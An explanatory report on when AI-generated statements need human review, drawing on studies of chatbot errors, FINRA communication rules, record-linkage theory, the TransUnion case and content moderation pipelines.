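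The models behind those answers are long out of date, and they were already improving. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. In 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). An organisation can't infer its own error rate from any of these studies, but they do suggest which kinds of statement to worry about.

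*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a task closer to the publisher's. The tools were given up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 answers contained unsupported statements. The tools often described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, or turned one person's opinion into a general fact. Few of the errors were wrong names or numbers. The 30% rate is only a rough guide, because the sample was small and a single author judged the answers.

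By contrast, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found false or unsupported content in 31.4% of 800 ordinary exchanges between users and 25 models, rising to 60% for questions about numbers and for questions about dates. The results probably differ because the tools in the TikTok study could copy names and dates from documents, whereas a chatbot in conversation often has to recall or calculate them. The invented publisher's AI works from filings and news, so its editors should expect the TikTok pattern, in which dates are mostly right and errors are mostly in interpretation.

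### Accusations against identifiable people

An AI can attribute an allegation to someone who shares the accused person's name, report a charge as a conviction, or supply a motive that nobody has reported. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a month in which Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, got his news only from chatbots. When searchers found a missing toddler alive, xAI's Grok wrote that her mother had abandoned her to go on holiday. Roy did not find that motive in any news report.

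Some claims imply an accusation without using accusing words. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened an investigation after judges quashed the murder conviction of a man who had spent 38 years in prison. The police had begun the new investigation while the appeal was under way. The error made them look slow, and the BBC journalist who rated the answer called it "materially unfair" to them. A trigger that searches for words like "fraud" and "arrested" would not have sent the sentence for review.

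Wikipedia has one of the strictest published policies on claims about living people. Editors must immediately remove unsourced or poorly sourced contentious material about them. An allegation against a public figure needs several reliable third-party sources. If the person isn't a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime unless a court has convicted them. Most Wikipedia edits go live at once, so the policy mainly governs what volunteers remove. It doesn't normally cover companies, which can also sue for libel. A business publisher that adopts the policy should extend it to companies and apply it before publication.

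An editor reviewing an accusation can check whether the source refers to the same person, what stage the case has reached and whether anything has changed since the source was published. The editor can also ask the accused for a response, which an AI without permission to send email can't do.

Courts have so far said little about who is liable when an AI invents an accusation. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been sued for embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and he had not believed the claim. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its AI, and they settled in August 2025. A publisher would struggle to use OpenAI's defence, because its clients pay for profiles they expect to be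 able to believe, and a footnote about AI errors would do little to change that expectation.

### Health and legal statements

Health advice is often dangerous because of what it leaves out, even when every sentence is correct. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites a study of four chatbots whose answers left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. The paper also cites an answer that wrongly recommended water for infants. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* lists omitting vulnerable groups of patients and distorting risk among the typical errors. A reviewer who checks each sentence against a source will miss what the AI left out. Reviewers also need a list of what the text must contain, such as who must not take the medicine and which symptoms need a doctor.

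Error rates vary by study, and there is little evidence comparing types of advice. Reviewers in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* judged 16 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers potentially unsafe, 11 of them with moderate or major consequences. *Assessing the Quality of AI Responses to Patient Concerns About Axial Spondyloarthritis*, on an inflammatory disease of the spine, found the lowest accuracy in advice on treatment and medication (average score 19.3) and the highest in advice on diagnosis (20.4), but this gap is too small to justify separate rules. A better reason to check treatment advice more closely is that a reader can act on a wrong dose the same day.

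People also get medical questions wrong, sometimes more often than chatbots do. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared answers about weight-loss operations and found that 17.34% of the experts' answers were incorrect, against 5.36% of the chatbots'. The raters marked none of ChatGPT-4's answers as incorrect. So an organisation can't justify reviewing health claims by assuming that a doctor knows better. Comparing the draft with the approved label or a current guideline is more reliable than having a doctor answer from memory, which may add errors.

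Drug companies have organised their checks this way for decades. In "medical, legal and regulatory" review, a medical reviewer examines the evidence for each claim in an advertisement, a lawyer looks for liability and a regulatory specialist compares the wording with the drug's approved uses. Britain's industry code, from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, requires a doctor or pharmacist to certify promotional material in its final form, with no later amendments (a dentist may certify material for purely dental products). If an AI model shortens a certified paragraph to fit a phone screen, the certificate no longer covers it, even if the shorter version looks harmless. Any change to approved text must therefore trigger another review.

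Drug companies in the United States usually send their promotional material to the Food and Drug Administration when they first use it. For drugs that the agency approved early, on limited evidence, they generally have to submit it in advance. The agency therefore receives material sooner when the evidence is weaker, and a company could make the same distinction in its own triggers for human review.

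Errors in AI statements about the law tend to concern where a rule applies, when it applies or whom it binds. One Perplexity answer was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Gemini's answer to a BBC question was that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, but the ban covered only selling and supplying them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive questions. But several chatbots presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and some gave outdated figures as current. Someone who relies on such an answer may miss a deadline or never claim money they are owed.

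A reviewer can open the official text and check where it applies, when it took effect and whom it covers. Checking a tax rate takes a few minutes, but checking a sentence that applies a general rule to a particular case may take a lawyer an hour, and the supplier's policy may already require a qualified reviewer for it.

### Promises about price, returns and refunds

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument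 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline said it would comply. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but companies cite it as a warning, probably because others might have tried the same argument.

A non-expert could have caught this error, because the correct answer was on the airline's own website. But sending every refund question to a person would defeat the purpose of a chatbot. It would be cheaper to have the chatbot show fixed, approved wording on refunds, with a trigger that sends the customer to staff whenever a reply would promise anything beyond that wording.

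The system for checking promises about investments is much more elaborate. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes rules for American brokers. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* determines when a "principal", a registered supervisor at the firm, must approve a text before anyone uses it.

| What the broker sends | Who checks it, and when |
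|---|---|
| Retail communication, to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal approves it before use |
| Retail communication on an interactive forum, or one that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm | The firm supervises it as it would correspondence, without mandatory prior approval |
| Correspondence, to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm supervises and reviews it under its own procedures |
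| Institutional communication, only to professional investors | The firm sets its own procedures, with staff training and follow-up if it doesn't review everything first |

Whether a claim needs approval here depends on its reach, audience and purpose. A sentence that needs no approval when it goes to 25 customers may need it when it goes to 26. One advantage is that software can count recipients reliably, but the count doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

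FINRA went further with forecasts, barring brokers from predicting an investment's performance except in a few cases, such as a price target in a research report, if the target had a reasonable basis. On 15 October 2026 the SEC approved another exception. Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026) explains that brokers may give projected or targeted returns if they disclose the assumptions and risks, record the source and have procedures to ensure the projection suits its intended audience. FINRA has yet to set the starting date, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. Once the change takes effect, a compliance program that blocks the words "expected return" will be too strict for some readers, and somebody will have to judge whether the audience can understand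 the risks.

FINRA also wants to loosen prior approval. Under its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), each broker would decide which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. The broker would have to consider eight factors, including the product's complexity, the author's experience, how the text reaches readers and whether it contains rankings or comparisons. FINRA cites the speed and volume of AI-generated text as one reason for the change. The proposal isn't in force and would need a separate filing and SEC approval, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review*. Corso's *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (2026) reports that state regulators have meanwhile urged FINRA to watch brokers' use of AI more closely.

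### Comparisons and claims of effectiveness

Comparative claims can mislead customers and investors, and they take business from the competitors who lose the comparison. "The fastest-growing haulier in the north" may be true of revenue and false of profit, or true only because the AI left out two larger rivals. FINRA requires brokers to disclose every material difference between the investments they compare. For advertising in general, the US Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

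AI also broadens claims that were sound in the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines summaries that turn a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients everywhere. For example, "the drug reduced pain in 300 adults" becomes "the drug reduces pain", and a reader with a sick child may not realise that nobody tested it on children. The reviewer can check who took part, what the comparison was, how long the trial lasted and who measured the result.

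FINRA's figures are rare evidence on whether comparisons are riskier than other content. When a fund ranks itself against others in a category it created, the broker must file the advertisement at least ten business days before use and wait for any changes. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff found 176 of 1,315 such filings (13%) non-compliant, compared with 10% of all material that brokers filed after use. FINRA has therefore proposed to let brokers file these comparisons after use too.

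New firms did far worse, with 889 of 1,295 filings by brokers in their first year (69%) non-compliant. These made up about four-fifths of all failures among material filed before use. An inexperienced author was a much stronger warning sign than a comparison in the text. Prior approval did not prevent these failures, since the rule already requires a principal to approve every text before the firm files it. The figures don't transfer directly to AI, because people run these firms and the failures range widely in seriousness. They are still a good reason to treat a new model, prompt or data source like a new author and hold more of its output for review in the first few months, including categories that would normally go out unreviewed.

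### Quotations and attributions

In the EBU study, journalists found significant quotation errors in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The rate was 4% for Copilot, which quoted least, and 20% for Gemini. Some quotations were invented, and others were paraphrases inside quotation marks. For example, a British union leader had spoken of "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity quoted as "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although its source named the right speaker.

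Exact quotations are the easiest category to check. Software can search the source for each quotation and send an editor only the ones it can't find, along with any translations. The editor then needs to confirm the speaker and read the surrounding sentences, because an accurate quotation can still mislead if the AI has cut the qualification that followed it.

Unattributed opinions are harder to catch. Hagar and colleagues found that a senator's view from a hearing could come out as a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. A program that checks quotations would miss that sentence because it has no quotation marks. A reviewer has to ask who made the claim and whether the source presents it as fact.

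References need the same care. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found a fabricated reference in 35.3% of responses from models released in 2026. Those models ran without web search, and a model with search may do much better. But search doesn't ensure that a source supports the sentence that cites it. In Roy's month of chatbot news, 311 links led to a real article, but only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary. A person therefore has to find the supporting passage in the source, not just open the link.

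### Claims of cause

A person should check claims that one event caused another. "Profits fell because of the new chief executive" is an accusation of incompetence, and the AI may have evidence only that profits fell after the executive arrived. In the EBU study, Copilot misleadingly implied that Elon Musk had left his post as an adviser to President Trump because of a controversy over a gesture.

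*CLEAR-3K* (2025) suggests a reason for such mistakes. It tested whether language models could tell when one statement explains another, and found that they relied heavily on shared vocabulary, so they tended to mistake two sentences about the same subject for cause and effect. Larger models were better at recognising real explanations but also more likely to see false ones where the wording overlapped. Newer models may have overcome this, but people still make similar mistakes. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cite, and found that 27.2% of the guideline statements expressed causation more strongly than the research did, or otherwise didn't match it. The studies mostly used "associated", while the guidelines tended to use "benefit".

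*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI can find misleading passages in news, lists signs of misleading causal claims that a reviewer can look for, including a sequence of events presented as proof, no explanation of how one event could have led to the other, and a selection of only the cases that fit. In many profiles, the quickest remedy is a drafting rule that lets the AI write "after" on its own but "because" only when it names a source that makes the causal claim. The editor then needs to review only the sentences whose main point is the cause.

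### Newsrooms that review everything

News organisations rarely sort claims this finely. Under the Associated Press's August 2023 standards, staff must treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. The New York Times's 2024 newsroom principles require journalists to vet the facts that go into such a tool and editors to review what comes out. Both rules require a person to review a founding year as well as an accusation. BBC guidance calls for active editorial oversight and approval, appropriate to the nature of the use.

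Having a person check every statement is simpler than using a trigger list, and it removes the risk that a detector will miscategorize a statement. It is also affordable for a newsroom that uses AI for a small share of its work. But a publisher with 10,000 statements a month would need several editors, who would spend most of their time checking addresses.

The Associated Press had already made an exception for one kind of routine text, company earnings reports. In 2014 it began generating thousands of them from financial data and fixed templates. Editors checked the reports at first, but the AP later published most of them without a check. Templates can't invent a motive or a quotation, but they can still apply a sound formula to the wrong number. In July 2015 one report gave a 71% fall in Netflix's share price since January. The calculation hadn't adjusted for a seven-for-one share split,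 and an investor who had held on since January had more than doubled their money.

### Four tests for any statement

The seven kinds of claim overlap and do not cover everything an AI might write. An organisation can use four tests to help decide whether a person should check a statement that fits none of them. The first is severity, the harm the statement would cause if it were wrong. The second is reversibility, how fully a correction would undo that harm. The third is checkability, whether a source exists that settles the question. The fourth is whether the statement depends on a contested judgement, one on which informed people would disagree even with the same documents.

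The severity and reversibility tests determine whether to hold a statement, and the checkability and judgement tests determine whether software or a person should review it. Software can compare a number with a filing, but only a person can decide whether "misled investors" is fair. The table applies the tests to the invented publisher.

| Invented statement | Severity | Reversibility | Checkable? | Contested? | Rule |
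|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Founded in 1987" | Low | Fairly good | Yes, in the company register | No | Release, with a random sample |
| "Annual profit was £41 million", about a listed company | High | Poor once people trade on it | Yes, in the accounts | Seldom | Software compares it with the accounts, then an editor approves |
| "Aldmoor Group owns Tarn Freight" | Medium to high | Poor once clients copy it | Partly | Sometimes | Needs its own rules, because "owns" has several meanings |
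| "Tarn expects sales to grow 5%" | Medium | Moderate | Yes, in Tarn's announcement | No, as a report of what Tarn expects | Release if the source and date match |
| "Tarn will outgrow its rivals" | Medium to high | Moderate | No | Yes | Editor reviews or deletes |
| A quotation from Tarn's chair | Medium | Moderate | Yes, word for word | Only in its context | Software matches the words, and an editor sees the failures |
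| "A director hid losses" | Very high | Very poor | Partly | Often | Editor reviews every one |

The profit figure shows why a category such as "routine facts" is too broad. It seems as easy to check as a founding year and to need as little judgement, but an error in financial news can do far more harm. In September 2008 a 2002 report of United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced online without its original date, and an investment newsletter passed it to Bloomberg terminal users as news. Shares in United's parent company lost about three-quarters of their value within minutes. They recovered most of it the same day, but that didn't help investors who had already sold at $3. The report had been accurate in 2002, so an editor who checked its facts but not its date would have approved it.

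A person should check financial figures when an error could do serious harm. The publisher could define these as figures on profits, dividends, debts, insolvency and takeover bids at listed companies, and it should require a date with each one. Software checks the figures first because an editor who reads "£41 million" is no better than a program at sensing whether it is accurate. The editor then looks for errors caused by a share split, a change of accounting year or the use of a six-year-old report.

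A quotation can also be an accusation. Suppose a former employee tells a newspaper that a director "stole from the pension fund", and the AI copies the words exactly. The quotation passes the checkability test, but in English law somebody who repeats a libel can be liable as if they had made the allegation themselves, so quoting accurately is not a defence on its own. A statement that falls into two categories should follow the stricter rule, which here is the rule for accusations.

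Under these tests, it is sometimes better to publish first and have a person check afterwards. If a food company recalls a product that contains undeclared peanuts, an error in the notice could be fatal, but so could leaving it unpublished over a weekend until an editor is free. Holding the notice for approval would protect the publisher more than the reader. Instead, the publisher can copy the official notice word for word, have software confirm the match, publish it with a link to the original and ask an editor to read it immediately afterwards.

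Some statements, by contrast, are contested but trivial, such as "Tarn has a friendly culture". An editor could spend ten minutes on the evidence and still not know whether that's true. It's better to forbid the AI to write such statements. Nothing is lost, and the review queue is shorter for the statements that matter.

The publisher can now estimate the work, leaving aside ownership and other relationships. Suppose 250 of its 7,000 routine facts could move a share price, 300 of its 800 forecasts and comparisons are the AI's own, and software fails to match 60 of its 500 quotations. Editors would check these and all 200 accusations, a total of 810 out of 8,500 statements. At 20 minutes for each accusation and five for each of the others, they would need about 118 hours a month, less than one full-time job.

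## When does a stated relationship need human judgement?

The estimate of 118 hours leaves out the publisher's 1,500 monthly statements about relationships, which can be wrong in more ways than a statement of a single fact. To check "Tarn Freight was founded in 1987", an editor looks up one company and one date. But "Aldmoor Group owns Tarn Freight" can be false even if both companies exist and a reliable source names them in the same sentence.

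### Right names, wrong link

"Owns" may mean having all the shares, most of the votes or just the power to decide what a company does. Under international accounting standards, a shareholder can control a company with less than half of the votes, for instance when the other shareholders are many and scattered. Aldmoor might therefore control Tarn with 48% of the votes, and an editor needs to know who holds the other 52% before choosing a word.

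Two records either describe the same person or they don't, but the sources may lack the birth date that would settle it. When an AI claims that one event caused another, both may have happened, but one may only have followed the other. Whether two statements contradict each other depends on their dates and definitions. Aldmoor's annual report and the news article could both be right if Aldmoor bought another 5% of Tarn after the report's closing date. An AI that records a contradiction here might discard the newer source.

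A wrong link between companies can introduce errors into other statements, whereas a wrong founding year usually affects only one line of one profile. If Tarn has six subsidiaries, software that draws up group structures from "Aldmoor owns Tarn" will place all six under Aldmoor, along with their staff, debts and court cases. American sanctions generally extend to any company in which sanctioned parties hold 50% or more. If Aldmoor came under sanctions, a bank that relied on the profile might freeze Tarn's account even though Aldmoor holds only 48% of Tarn.

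Biologists face the same problem on a far larger scale. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.2 million gene annotations taken by curators from published experiments support more than a billion inferred ones. On average, an error in one of the original annotations could spread to over 800 others.

Matches across several sources can also contradict each other. A program may match a director in a filing to a person in a news article, and that person to an entry in a court register, but find that the filing and the register don't match. According to *Approaches to Multiple Record Linkage*, by Sadinle, Hall and Fienberg, the most common approach is to compare the lists two at a time and then reconcile such discrepancies ad hoc. If the publisher's software accepts every link, one bad match merges two people's histories.

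### Two cut-offs and a band for review

Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) set out a rule for dividing identity matches between software and people. The rule gives each pair of records one of three outcomes: link, non-link or "possible link", which goes to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter worked at Canada's national statistics office, which needed to combine large files about the same population.

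Their method uses two rates for each field, such as the name: how often it agrees when the records belong to the same person (m), and how often it agrees when they belong to different people (u). The weight of an agreement is the logarithm of m divided by u, which is normally positive. A disagreement normally has a negative weight, and a missing field counts as zero. Agreement on a rare name has a higher weight than agreement on a common one because strangers seldom share rare names. If the fields are independent, the pair's score is the sum of the weights.

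The probabilities below are invented. Logarithms are base 10, so a weight of 2 means the result is 100 times as likely for one person as for two.

| Field | Agrees if same person (m) | Agrees if different people (u) | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 95% | 1% | +1.98 | −1.30 |
| Birth date (month and year) | 98% | 0.2% | +2.69 | −1.70 |
| Address | 70% | 0.1% | +2.85 | −0.52 |

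A differing address counts only slightly against a match, because people move. The organisation next sets limits on how often it may link different people and how often it may reject true matches. These limits determine the upper and lower cut-offs. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any workable pair of limits, no other rule based on the same comparisons leaves a smaller share of pairs between the cut-offs for a person to review.

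The next table applies two sets of limits. Under the looser set, the software may link at most 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people and reject at most 1% of true matches. The tighter set lowers these limits to 1 in 100,000 and 0.1%.

| What agrees | Score | Looser limits | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.5 | Link | Link |
| Birth date and address | 4.2 | Link | Link |
| Name and birth date | 4.1 | Link | Review |
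| Name and address | 3.1 | Link | Review |
| Birth date only | 0.9 | Review | Review |
| Address only | −0.1 | Reject | Review |
| Name only | −0.2 | Reject | Review |
| Nothing | −3.5 | Reject | Reject |

Suppose the publisher compares 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are true matches. Under the looser limits, clerks review about 210 pairs and the software makes about ten errors: three false links and seven missed matches. Under the tighter limits, the software makes fewer than one error on average, but clerks review about 1,600 pairs. In nearly 1,000 of those pairs, the records belong to different people who share a name. Fellegi and Sunter warned that a process which leaves too many pairs for clerks to review is "of doubtful utility".

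The example also has a flaw that changing the limits can't fix. Adding the weights assumes that two different people with the same name are no more likely than any other two people to share an address. A father and son with the same name may well live together, and the looser limits would link them despite their different birth dates. Twins at one address share everything but a first name, and even the tighter limits would link them. A publisher could use a fixed rule to send any pair with conflicting birth dates or first names to a human reviewer, whatever the score.

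Sending every pair to a person doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides from the Basque statistics office, compares an all-clerical matching exercise with a computer-assisted one in 1990. The clerical exercise took 3,000 clerks six months and had a false match rate of 5%. In 1990 a computer matched 75% of the records, 200 clerks finished in six weeks, and the false match rate was 0.2%. The exercises may have differed in other ways, but the clerks clearly made errors too.

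### TransUnion and the wrong Sergio Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told him that Nissan wouldn't sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name.

The alert came from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit agencies. Since 2002 it had sold businesses an extra check against a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom Americans generally may not trade. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only first and last names.

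Comparing birth dates would have cleared Ramirez. According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020) to its Supreme Court petition, his credit report gave his birth year as 1976 and his middle initial as L. The two men he supposedly matched were Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Their birth dates were on the same report, and TransUnion already used a second identifier for other records, such as tax liens.

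TransUnion had also been warned in 2010, when another appeals court upheld a verdict against it over the same product and named a birth-date comparison as a step it could have taken. The company instead began to require an exact name match, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. That is still about 5,000 false alerts for every million people checked. At trial, TransUnion had no data to show that any alert was correct.

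Even a fairly telling match is weak evidence when true matches are very rare. According to LIMSWiki's encyclopedia entry *Record linkage*, Fellegi and Sunter framed their rule in error rates and left out the prior chance of a match, which Bayes' theorem can add. Suppose the chance that a given car buyer is a given listed man is one in a million. With the invented weights above, a shared name makes it about 95 times as likely, but that is still only around one in 10,000.

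TransUnion also changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match". In Fellegi and Sunter's scheme, a clerk reviews a possible link before anyone acts on it, but TransUnion sent its potential matches straight to the customer. The salesman had both sets of birth dates in front of him and refused to look into the matter. He had no duty to resolve the match and could avoid trouble by refusing the sale.

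Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. It held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered a real injury, because calling someone a potential terrorist was close enough to defamation. The other 6,332 could not claim damages over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone during the period the case covered. The ruling gives publishers a good reason to hold doubtful links before release, though European data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate when a company only stores it.

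Mistaken matches affect some groups more than others. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the US consumer finance regulator, states that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the US Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. It also cites a court's figure of more than 125,000 Americans named David Smith. With names that common, even a matching birth date may not be enough to confirm a match. The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the statute it interpreted still requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy.

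### Which links do language models get wrong?

Biomedical curators have tested language models on relationships more thoroughly than business publishers have. The curators extract statements such as "this gene represses that one" from papers and enter them in databases, much as the publisher does with statements about ownership.

Mraz, Curk and Zupan (2026), in *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tested medium-sized open models on 400 abstracts. The table compares Gemma-4-31B's results when it handled each abstract in one call with those of an older, smaller model trained on thousands of labelled examples. The F1 score combines the share of reported relationships that are correct with the share of true relationships that the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

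| Relationship | Cases in the test | Gemma (F1) | Trained model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs used together | 172 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| One chemical converts to another | 13 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Inhibits, treats or decreases | 1,192 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Binds to | 136 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Promotes, induces or increases | 1,751 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Explicit comparison | 13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Association without a clear mechanism | 2,759 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

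Gemma did worst on "association", the vaguest relationship. Where the human annotators had found only an association, it often reported that one thing increased, decreased or bound to the other. A model that made the same error when extracting business relationships would turn "works with" into "supplies". Inconsistent labels explain some of Gemma's poor result. In one abstract, the annotators chose "association" for two molecules although the text said that one binds to the other. If trained annotators can't apply a category consistently, a model's score in that category means little, and the publisher should define the relationship better before setting a threshold.

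A relationship can be hard to classify even when the two things it connects are already identified. In a test on *BioTriplex*, a collection of annotated papers, models received a gene and a disease and had to choose which of 21 relationships the text described. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models working from a few examples, reached an F1 of 0.54. A much smaller model trained on the collection reached 0.63.

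In another study, AI models got the genes wrong more often than the type of relationship between them. Park, Ha and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to extract 13,710 relationships from 2,051 articles for *GeneReL*, a database of plant genes. They checked 100 high-confidence extractions by hand. The relationship type was right in 98% and the genes in 91%, for an overall accuracy of 90%. In a second sample of 100 extractions, none of which appeared in an established database of protein interactions, the type was right in 90% but the genes in only 75%, and overall accuracy fell to 69%.

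Novelty could be a useful trigger for review. If the AI reports a parent company that no register lists, it may have found something new, but it may also have confused two companies with similar names. *Prompting large language models to extract chemical‒disease relation precisely and comprehensively* also suggests that ambiguous names cause errors. Older models scored an F1 of about 50%, which rose by about 20% when a further step resolved those names.

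Park and colleagues' pipeline rated 90.2% of its relationships "high confidence", but that rating measures how firmly the source states the claim. A false claim stated firmly, such as a newspaper's confident but mistaken report of a takeover, would get the same rating. The pipeline also reads each passage separately, so it can't resolve a conflict between two papers. It left 49.3% of the relationships unresolved or flagged for human review, nearly always because it couldn't tell which gene a name referred to.

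Wood and colleagues describe GOFlowLLM, a system that proposed 1,826 new annotations from 6,996 articles in under 57 hours. Curators checked a subset, agreeing with 86.7% of the chosen terms and judging the reasoning sound in 91.7% of cases. So in at least 5% of the checked cases, they found the reasoning sound but rejected the term, and a reviewer who reads only the AI's explanation could miss those errors. Wood and colleagues also found promising results for physical interactions and chemical reactions, but no published example of a system that extracts causal relationships together with suitable evidence.

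There is only weak evidence that a second model can reliably check the relationships a first model states. In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025), models had to count the correct relationships in another model's free-form answers. Only GPT-4o mini matched the human counts more than half the time, and it never reached 60%. That test was strict, though, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in these studies, so a publisher should measure its own error rates by relationship type.

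### Rules for the publisher's 1,500 relationships

A score can be enough to decide whether a stated relationship needs human review if the wording has one agreed meaning and the records contain enough detail to compare. If people would dispute the meaning, or a false link would do serious harm, a category rule that sends every relationship of that type to a reviewer is safer. The table divides the publisher's total, an invented figure, on that basis.

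| Relationship | Statements a month | What sends it to an editor | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ownership above 50%, with the percentage and both company numbers in a filing | 600 | A low score, or more than 20 other statements that depend on the link | 50 |
| Any other ownership or control | 200 | Category rule | 200 |
| A named person holds a post at a company | 450 | A score in the middle band | 45 |
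| A match that attaches a sanction, conviction or bankruptcy to someone | 30 | Category rule | 30 |
| Supplier, customer or partner | 120 | A low score | 15 |
| One event caused another | 60 | Category rule | 60 |
| Two sources contradict each other | 40 | Category rule | 40 |

At eight minutes each, the 440 reviews would take about 59 hours a month. With the 118 hours for other statements, the total is 177 hours, slightly more than one full-time job.

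The trigger detector has to check for relationships stated inside a sentence as well as label the whole sentence. "Tarn Freight, an Aldmoor subsidiary, was founded in 1987" reads like a routine fact about a founding date, but it also claims that Aldmoor owns Tarn Freight.

Many of the 200 disputed ownership statements could skip human review if the AI stated the size of the shareholding instead of naming an owner. For example, it could write "Aldmoor Group held 48% of Tarn Freight on 31 December", and software could check the names, percentage and date against the annual report. An editor would be needed only if the publisher wanted to call Aldmoor the owner.

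## Which user content goes to human moderators?

On a social network or in a chatbot, the AI output to review is a decision about what a user wrote, such as whether to leave a post up, hide it, ban the account or alert somebody. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million records of restrictions that eight large social networks filed in the EU in the second half of 2025, too many for moderators to have considered each one.

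### From upload to police report

Suppose somebody posts a photo of a knife in a football group with the caption "Saturday you're finished". The platform first turns the photo into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images, but finds no match. A match would have been strong evidence because a person had already judged the original image, so the platform could have blocked the upload at once.

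A classifier, a model trained to recognise rule-breaking, then scores how likely the post is to break rules against threats, spam, nudity and so on. Typically the platform automatically removes a post with a very high score and leaves up one with a low score. Posts in between go to a queue for human moderators, much as Fellegi and Sunter's doubtful matches went to clerks. Other users can also send a post to the queue by reporting it.

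Moderators can review posts by priority instead of order of arrival. Meta, for example, ranks them by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The moderator who opens the knife post reads the comments around it. If Saturday is the day of a match and the rival fan replied with a joke, the moderator dismisses the flag. If this is the third such message to someone who has since left the group, the moderator passes it to a specialist team, which can look at the sender's other activity and decide whether to call the police.

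Chatbot companies use a similar sequence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag a conversation or account, trained staff assess it in context, and a small number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Google also combines automated systems with human review to find misuse of its generative AI products.

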